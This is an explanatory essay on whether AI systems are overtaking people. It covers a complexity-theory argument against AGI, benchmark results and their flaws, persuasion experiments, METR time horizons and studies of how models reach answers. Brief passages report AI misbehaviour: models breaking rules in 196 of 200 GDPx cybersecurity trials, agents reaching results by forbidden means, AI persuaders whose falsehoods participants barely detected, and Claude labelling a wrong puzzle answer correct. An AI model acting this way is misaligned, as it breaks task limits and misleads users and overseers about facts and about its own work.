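Dr Ingenia's method only has to succeed with some probability *δ*(*n*). Both *δ*(*n*) and *ε*(*n*) can be small, provided they are "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup> for some fixed *d* once *n* is large.

These requirements are very lenient. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and a person might show 8 of them, so a behaviour picked at random has a 0.78% chance of looking human. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the program needs to look human in only 0.79% of situations, and only one attempt in 10,000 to build it has to succeed. Van Rooij and colleagues also give Dr Ingenia error-free data, a free choice of learning method and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. They argue that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

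The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with cognition. The input is a size limit *k* and samples from a distribution of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most *k* bits always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program of that size is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>*a*</sup></sup>, where *a* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With *a* = 0.5 and *n* = 10,000, this margin over a coin toss is about 10⁻³⁰. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

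The rest of the proof shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

1. Suppose a fast learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour, and set *K* = *k*. There are two possible behaviours and one is correct, so chance is 1/2.
3. Run *M* many times on samples from this distribution, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best.
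4. If the best program beats chance by a non-negligible margin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, *M* has a non-negligible chance of finding a better-than-chance program on each run, so enough runs will almost certainly produce one. In the other case, no better-than-chance program exists. The procedure takes polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no such *M* exists, unless the standard assumptions about P and NP are false.

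The difficulty is searching for the right program, not getting enough examples. Suppose some program of at most a million bits is always right. About 70 million examples would almost certainly be enough to rule out every program within that limit that errs more than 1% of the time. But a learner that tried the programs one by one would have more than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> to test.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude about current AI

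van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which look human-like in casual tests but would behave quite differently from people under rigorous ones. They say that such systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much they improve. In their view the same holds for systems that model a single broad ability such as language, reasoning or perception. Nor can engineers build a mind piece by piece, they argue, because a tractable way to make the pieces and join them together would be a tractable way to build the whole.

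Even if the theorem were sound, it would not support all of this. Intractability describes how the resources needed grow as situations become more complex. It cannot by itself show that a given system has failed at a given size, or that engineers will fail by a given date, because that also depends on the actual resources needed at that size.

The theorem is also about building machines that resemble people, but a machine would have to do better than people to overtake them. The Go program that learned from the rules alone used no examples of human play, so Dr Ingenia's problem does not describe its training. A machine could in principle overtake people at science or programming similarly, by learning from whether its answers work.

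### The missing link to human behaviour

The more basic objection is that the proof is not about human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use *D* for the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce the problem, but in the reduction they use it for whatever distribution an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance contains. The reduction works only if *M* can learn from any distribution that a fast program can sample, and their appendix does require *M* to learn "regardless of the distribution".

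Real engineers need only a method that works on human behaviour. Such a method could fail completely on the distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance, so step 3 would not solve that problem and there would be no contradiction. If *D* can be any distribution, the theorem is true, but it shows only that some functions with fast programs are unlearnable, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. If *D* means human behaviour, nobody has shown that learning it is hard.

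Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of the game, and people rarely produce strings of words that break every rule of grammar. A problem that is hard in general can be easy in special cases with this kind of structure. Guerzhoy gives the example of SAT formulas in which every condition has only two parts, such as "*A* or *B*". If *A* is false, *B* must be true, so a program can quickly follow the chain of forced choices instead of trying every combination. A proof that a particular formula is hard must be based on the details of that formula, and a proof about human behaviour must likewise be based on the details of that behaviour.

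He also shows the flaw by applying the proof to a different task. Let *s* be a photograph from ImageNet and let the behaviour be the label that people gave it. The proof applies unchanged, because it assumes nothing about *D* except that a fast program can sample it. It would therefore show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest learned to do it, with a success rate far above the 0.5% expected from five random guesses.

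Van Rooij and colleagues allow that AI-by-Learning may be solvable for small *n*, but this does not save the proof, because the 2012 network took in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 1.2 million bits each. The network also easily beat chance, which is all the theorem's standard requires. They could object that it does not see as people do, and some experiments support that, but the theorem does not require it to.

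Guerzhoy admits that ImageNet might, in theory, be an intractable task that researchers managed anyway. He therefore gives a simpler example, in which a system learns to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program that considers only the 256 possible thresholds needs about 1,000 labelled images for a 99% chance of an error rate below 1%. This task is clearly tractable, yet the proof would apply to it too.

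The brightness program succeeds because it considers only thresholds. This preference for some solutions over others is called an inductive bias, and convolution gave the ImageNet network a weaker one. No bias suits every distribution, which is why learning fails in the general case. It is not known whether a suitable bias exists for human behaviour.

### Replies and possible repairs

van Rooij and colleagues published their article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, a peer-reviewed journal, and Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in the same journal in 2026. Van Rooij's side can point out that their theorem does not cover every imaginable distribution, only those that a fast program can sample. If cognition is a tractable computation, human behaviour belongs to that class. Guerzhoy answers that the class also contains a great many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour, and that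 these may be the only hard ones. For example, a fast program can produce the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly reverse it, but people do not behave like hash functions.

A more promising defence starts from van Rooij and colleagues' claim that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the proof. People who carry out long calculations write down the intermediate steps, and learning becomes much easier if the data include those steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a cipher, learning may be impossible, but that would be little evidence about minds. Most of the complicated procedures that people do follow already exist as computer code, which a learner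 could also read.

In 2026 van Rooij and Olivia Guest restated the theorem's conclusion for psychologists, writing that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. They did not respond there to Guerzhoy's objection, but they argued that every existing computational model of an ability such as reasoning or planning either handles a narrow range of situations or is intractable. That is a serious problem for theories of cognition, but brains can reason and plan, so the fault may lie in the theories.

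They also warned against treating AI models as explanations of the mind. According to Radboud University, where both of them work, they compared such models to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before they knew what caused the tides. The comparison is a good one and applies to Centaur, which predicts people's choices without explaining them. But it concerns whether a model explains how the mind works, not how well machines can perform.

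### What evolution implies about intractability

In his 2026 article, Guerzhoy turns to a more general argument about intractability, for people who accept that humans are purely physical. Evolution, a physical process, produced organisms that use language. Someone who still maintains that producing such organisms is intractable if P ≠ NP can say either that P = NP, so the problem was tractable, or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps with the help of the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described.

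Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event. Few experts share that doubt. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents thought that P ≠ NP. Most people will prefer to resolve the problem by dropping the supposition that producing language users is intractable.

Evolution on Earth solved only one case, and its resources, though enormous, were small compared with what an exponential search would need. Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that at most about 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived. If each had tried a different design, they could have covered every combination of about 130 yes-or-no choices. The part of the human genome that natural selection preserves contains about 500 million bits. So unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky, it cannot have produced humans by trying designs blindly. It must have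 advanced by small steps that selection could test along the way, which means that the problem had a structure it could exploit.

This argument counts against the claim that no feasible physical process can produce human-level language, but it does not show that a language model can learn such language from text, because evolution did not work from a collection of sentences.

The remaining possible limit is therefore narrower and concerns what a particular kind of system can learn from a particular kind of data. To prove it, someone would have to define human-level language precisely, describe the structure of human behaviour mathematically, and show that this structure doesn't help a learner with that system's inductive bias. The proof would also have to cover the situations people typically face, not just the worst cases. Nobody has done this, and nobody has proved that such learning is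 feasible either. Guerzhoy expects that if a machine ever reaches human-level language, someone will demonstrate it before anyone proves it possible.

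## Test scores of machines and people, domain by domain

The most direct way to find out whether machines do better than people is to give both the same tests. Psychologists have designed tests of human abilities for more than a century, and Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted them to give AI systems an AGI score. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their co-authors include people who disagree about a great deal, such as Eric Schmidt, a former Google CEO, and Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

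Hendrycks and colleagues started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it by giving many people many tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made the rest into ten domains worth ten points each, so a system that can do everything on their list scores 100.

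| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
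| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil, without making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

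GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but that gain is not a sound basis for extrapolating to 100. GPT-5 already has full marks in two domains, and 22 of the 43 points it lacks are in the three memory domains, where it gained only two points over GPT-4. It scored zero for storing new memories, which is consistent with Sutton's complaint that a model's weights don't change during use. Many products now save notes and give them to the model later, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as memory.

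The total also depends on how one combines the domain scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, so excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that penalizes uneven profiles. An extreme case is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score zero, because one of its ten scores is zero. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. A system that forgets everything can still be useful for many tasks, though it could not replace a colleague.

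*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in an AI system, even when the procedure is standardized. People who can repeat a long string of digits tend to do well at other mental tasks too. Centaur could recall 256 digits, but this doesn't show that it was far more intelligent than any human.

The scores are also becoming outdated. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model* still used those from 2025, although several generations of models have appeared since GPT-5.

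In March 2026, Google DeepMind published an alternative, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also divides cognition into ten abilities, but its list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows). It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of people, then finding where each system falls in the range of human results. This would be more informative than a single pass mark because it would show whether a system beats half of all people or nearly all of them. The tests needed for some of the abilities don't exist yet, so DeepMind launched a contest to create them (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

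### Mathematics and expert questions

Machines have advanced fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with computer-checkable answers. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

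Tier 4 has no human score. The closest comparison is a 2025 contest held by Epoch, in which about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists worked in eight teams on easier FrontierMath problems. They had four and a half hours and could use the internet, and the average team solved about 19%. Astra has therefore probably overtaken any single mathematician at problems of this kind, since each one knows only a few of the fields involved. But the problems have known answers, and choosing a good question or proving a new theorem takes other skills.

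The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, with 2,500 questions written by specialists in fields from classics to chemistry. The two organizations rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so the first scores, all below 10%, were low partly by design. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5% without search or other tools. No person has a score on the whole exam, and anyone who took it would presumably do well in one or two subjects and badly in the rest. The exam is therefore a poor test of whether machines have overtaken specialists, who only need to outperform machines in their own subject.

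### Unfamiliar puzzles

People who think language models mainly repeat what they have read want to test them on problems they haven't seen. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, devised by the researcher François Chollet. Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People can do this without training, and every task was solved by at least two of the people the ARC Prize Foundation tested.

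The foundation also runs a yearly competition for programs that must work offline. The 2025 winner solved 24.03% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 results came out on 4 December. The winner reached 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games without instructions, is harder. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the foundation launched the test in March 2026. The score measures efficiency as well as success, so the models did better than that figure suggests. Under the rules at launch, a system that needed 100 actions to finish a level that a good human player finished in 10 earned (10/100)², or 1%, for that level.

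In September GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only notes it has written. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record of the game when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at several settings for reasoning length.

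| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 60 points at medium effort. Running the model with less reasoning also cost more, because it needed more moves.

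Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the score and adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The headline goes too far, because the harness contains no knowledge of the games and cannot supply the answers. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning available between moves, as memory does for a human player. The standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with models tested in the same way, while the higher score with the harness is better evidence of what Astra can do when its developer sets it up well.

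People can solve all the environments, and Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it has overtaken typical players at this kind of game. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with the adapter, and that a small team, Tufa Labs, has won the offline competition with 72.56%. The critics' suggestion that models would fail on new tasks was reasonable in March, but on these tasks it held for only about six months.

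### Work on a computer

Longer and messier tasks have been harder for machines. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 office and professional tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim, for example, the agent must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among confusing receipts, look up an employee number in an old report, notice an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about a discrepancy.

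In June 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. With credit for partly completed tasks, it scored 54.8%, so it typically did about half the work without finishing. The same model scored 83.5% on an older version of the test, where the median task takes a person two minutes. The human standard is less exact. Two people completed every task to check that it was possible, but they were annotators working on the test, not a sample of office workers.

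The agents rarely failed at clicking or programming. They forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their results. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Some tasks that people found easy remained hard for the agents.

Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's best model, so this score probably understates what agents can do now. But *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a newer study, dated 27 November 2026, that also found significant gaps between agents and people on long tasks across computers, phones and the web.

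AI agents did even worse on professional work in GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November 2026. According to Tamindir's Turkish report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), the test covers 11 fields, from chip design to law, and gives agents up to eight hours per task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

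The 12% may not measure ability alone. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and that Astra moves into first place without three fields where the filters intervene. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and benefit if models seem to need more of it. The ranking also compares AI systems only with each other, so it doesn't show how many of the tasks a human professional would finish in eight hours.

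### Persuasion

Researchers have compared machines with experts most carefully in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, without being told which it was, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

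The human persuaders included online workers, the best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. Another 19 persuaders were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The top performers in the skilled groups could win up to £1,000.

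| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. The debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement and still left them 4.1 points behind the AI. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters.

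The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had told them falsehoods.

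The models did not need better arguments than a world champion's to win, because they could produce more arguments in the same time. Even if this is speed rather than skill, it is a real advantage, as it is for a calculator, and an opponent in a text debate cannot make the AI slow down.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

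Most of the effects had faded by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were strangers to their persuaders and communicated only in writing. Software prevented the human persuaders from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited, which may have made them slower than usual. The experiments are strong evidence that AI has overtaken experts at persuading strangers in a text chat, but they do not cover speeches, courtrooms or conversations between friends.

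### Memory, other people and physical objects

The AI's success at persuasion might suggest that it understands people well, and participants rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers. GPT-5 also got full marks from Hendrycks and colleagues for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. In one of their questions, a shopper called Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps, and the system has to recognise that she probably doesn't know they are mouldy. But good answers to such questions evidently don't ensure good social judgment during a task, since the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often failed to realise that they needed to ask their user something.

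GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, where the task is to infer a rule for sorting cards from being told only "right" or "wrong". Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which requires something similar, suggest that this gap has narrowed a lot. They are much weaker evidence about learning over months, because a test that lasts a few hours cannot show whether a machine would get better at a job over a year, as an employee does.

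Machines score worst at handling physical objects. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Nine language models each controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing programs, while separate software kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for themselves. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, completed 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks and could play a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and the nine models placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

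The controls may account for some of this. The main problem was grasping, and the robots never moved a box by closing their fingers round it. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the company Robocurve changed only the tools that Astra used to control them. Astra had stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, and with the new tools it did so in all ten. The typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. A person who had to control a robot by writing programs might also struggle with laundry, so the results are more useful for comparing machines with each other than with people.

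These results show that machine abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as researchers call them. A system that solves research problems in mathematics may fail at an expense claim. A person's ability in one of these areas is a fairly good guide to their ability in the other, because anyone who can do the mathematics has had years of practice at running their own affairs. A model's training doesn't guarantee such practice. This unevenness is a reason to doubt that machines will overtake people at a single moment, and it makes any one test a poor guide to performance on the others.

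### METR's time horizon

The research group METR, based in Berkeley, tries to put many tasks on a single scale by asking how long each would take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. METR times people on them, or estimates the time where it has no measurement, and then has each model attempt them. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success, *p*, for a task that takes a person time *t*:

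*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)</sup>)

For each model, the fit determines *β*, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half.

The 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, is much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model, on an older version of METR's tasks. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.41, so doubling the length of a task from nearly five hours would reduce the chance of success only from 50% to 40%. The curve is rather flat, so a small change in the data can move the 50% point a long way.

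A headline horizon can also be misleading about reliability. Taken literally, the curve gives the model a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. The curve can't be trusted that far from the middle, but a company that needs a job done properly every time can't rely on the 50% figure. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found in 2025 that contractors new to its code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it, so a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might take an insider an hour or two.

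*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold in those 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months on average.

But the 12-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough shorter and longer tasks, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the longest tasks in the set. The next record-holder, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about 16 hours, which *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* places at the upper edge of METR's range. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Above that length, the result depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve, because there are too few harder tasks to show where the model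 starts to fail.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

Going from 12 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8 doublings, and the date depends on how long each doubling takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 196 days for the period since 2019. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months. The table assumes that the 80% horizon stays as far below the 50% horizon as it was for Opus 4.5, which adds 3.4 doublings.

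| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 167 hours | 80% horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | after 11 months, in January 2027 | after 21 months, in November 2027 |
| Four months | after 15 months, in May 2027 | after 29 months, in July 2028 |
| 196 days | after about 25 months, in February 2028 | after 46 months, in December 2029 |

The starting point is as uncertain as the speed. At four months per doubling, the remaining doublings would take five months if the true horizon in February 2026 was 66 hours (1.3 doublings), or 20 months if it was 5 hours (five doublings).

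Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes a METR review of progress at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate draws on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, so it does not translate directly into time horizons. If it did, models might already have reached a one-month horizon by the end of 2026, but METR's tasks would be too short to show it.

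*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap is widening. Lee suggests that one reason is that benchmark tasks are well defined and easy to check, while real tasks often depend on other people and have goals that can change along the way. So even if the 50% horizon does reach 167 hours in 2027, that would mean that a model can do half of a set of well-defined, easily checked month-long software projects, not that it can do half of what employees do in a month.

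### Leaks, faulty tasks and missing tests

A score can be too high because the test questions were in the model's training data. Suppose a model would get 40% of new questions right, but it has already trained on 30% of a test's questions and memorized their answers. It will score 30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%, which is 58%. Developers train on so much text that it is hard to rule this out, which is why ARC Prize keeps some of its tasks secret. FrontierMath's problems are also unpublished, but OpenAI paid for the test and has access to many of them. Epoch withholds some problems from OpenAI.

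Errors in a test can also make its scores misleading. Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found published evidence against about 29% of the official answers. If all of those answers are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 71% on those questions, and a model that scored higher would have to be repeating some of the official mistakes.

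Long tasks are particularly hard to mark. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route, where a marking program that checks only the places along the way could give an agent credit for a driving route. The test's marking was checked for such loopholes, and for correct answers that it would reject. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a newer test, WeaveBench, in which the judge inspects logs, screenshots and the agent's actions as well as the finished files. This helps to catch agents that reach the right result by forbidden means. In GDPx, models broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

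Comparisons between models need care even when the test is sound. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Harnesses also differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets agents type commands on *OSWorld 2.0*, while most of the official results come from agents that can only use the screen. It also uses the same model as agent, simulated user and judge, which might make the judge lenient. Any effect is probably small, since a model judges only about 12% of the benchmark's total score.

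Better questions and fairer comparisons would fix most of these problems, but some abilities have no good test. DeepMind's contest invited tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (such as planning and resisting distraction) and social cognition, because DeepMind saw the largest gaps in testing there. Agents seem to lack similar abilities when they forget an instruction or fail to ask a question. Developers most quickly improve the abilities they can measure, so the published scores may overstate how close machines are to matching people across the full range of abilities.

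## Experiments on how models reach their answers

Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, illustrates the problem of machine intelligence with a horse that stamps out the answers to sums. Spectators see correct answers and must decide whether the horse can do arithmetic.

Clever Hans was a real horse in Germany in the early 1900s. Superinteressante's *Hans Esperto, o cavalo alemão que sabia fazer contas matemáticas* describes how he tapped out the answers to sums and even questions about dates, such as the date of the next Friday if the eighth of the month is a Tuesday. A commission of experts found no fraud, and Hans could perform without his owner in the room. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could only hear the question. He also did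 badly when the questioner didn't know the answer. People tensed as Hans tapped. When he reached the right number, they relaxed without noticing it, and he stopped in response.

A child who gave the same answers would have shown that she could add, but we know much less about how a horse or a language model reaches an answer. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen (a different Bergen, at the same university) called current models generally intelligent in their *Nature* commentary. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think this conclusion is straightforward once people make fair comparisons and stop favouring human ways of doing things. Their critics reply that answers that would show an ability in a person don't show it in a model.

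### What other researchers infer from good answers

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, infers very little about understanding from fluent text. She and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to predict their messages. It could pass for one of them in small talk. But if a bear attacked one islander, who then asked how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus couldn't help, because it has never connected a word with a thing. Their story is an argument about meaning, not an experiment. Current models give sensible advice about bears, which suggests that text carries more information about the world than the story allows, though Bender could answer that people had already written that advice.

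The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik compares large models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have already found out. Her evidence comes from children, who learn by trying things. In 2023 she and two colleagues asked children, adults and models how to draw a circle without a compass. A round-bottomed teapot would work, but a ruler would not, even though rulers are associated with compasses. The models were better at saying which objects belong together than at choosing one that could be used to draw the circle. Those models are now several generations old, but Gopnik's wider point that children look for evidence themselves doesn't depend on the models' scores.

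In her essay in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell accepts that AI's achievements are real, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. She questions how far such successes generalize. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles with coloured grids and asked for both the rule and the answer. When OpenAI's o3 received the puzzles as text, it produced correct grids about as often as people did, but its rules relied more often than theirs on surface details that happened to fit.

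Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech, trains networks on physics instead of text. She has argued that language models can suggest ideas to scientists but can't do the hard part, simulating what would happen. Her evidence is how well networks trained on physics perform. In 2022 FourCastNet, which she helped to develop, produced a week's global weather forecast in under two seconds, and the European weather centre has run its own learned model daily since 2025. Forecasters can judge such a network by comparing its forecasts with the weather that follows, without deciding whether it understands weather.

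### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple looked for the point at which reasoning models, language models that write out long working before they answer, stop giving good answers. They used puzzles that they could lengthen without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so the minimum is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A program checked every move, and one illegal move counted as failure.

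Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks but began to fail at about eight. Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to near zero on every puzzle beyond some length. Ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles and worse on medium ones, and their accuracy also fell to near zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the length at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less working, although they were well below their output limit.

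In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues print part of Claude's working for two actors and two agents. Claude flagged a violation three times where there was none, then missed a real one and labelled its answer correct. The instructions had included a correct solution to this same puzzle as an example of the format.

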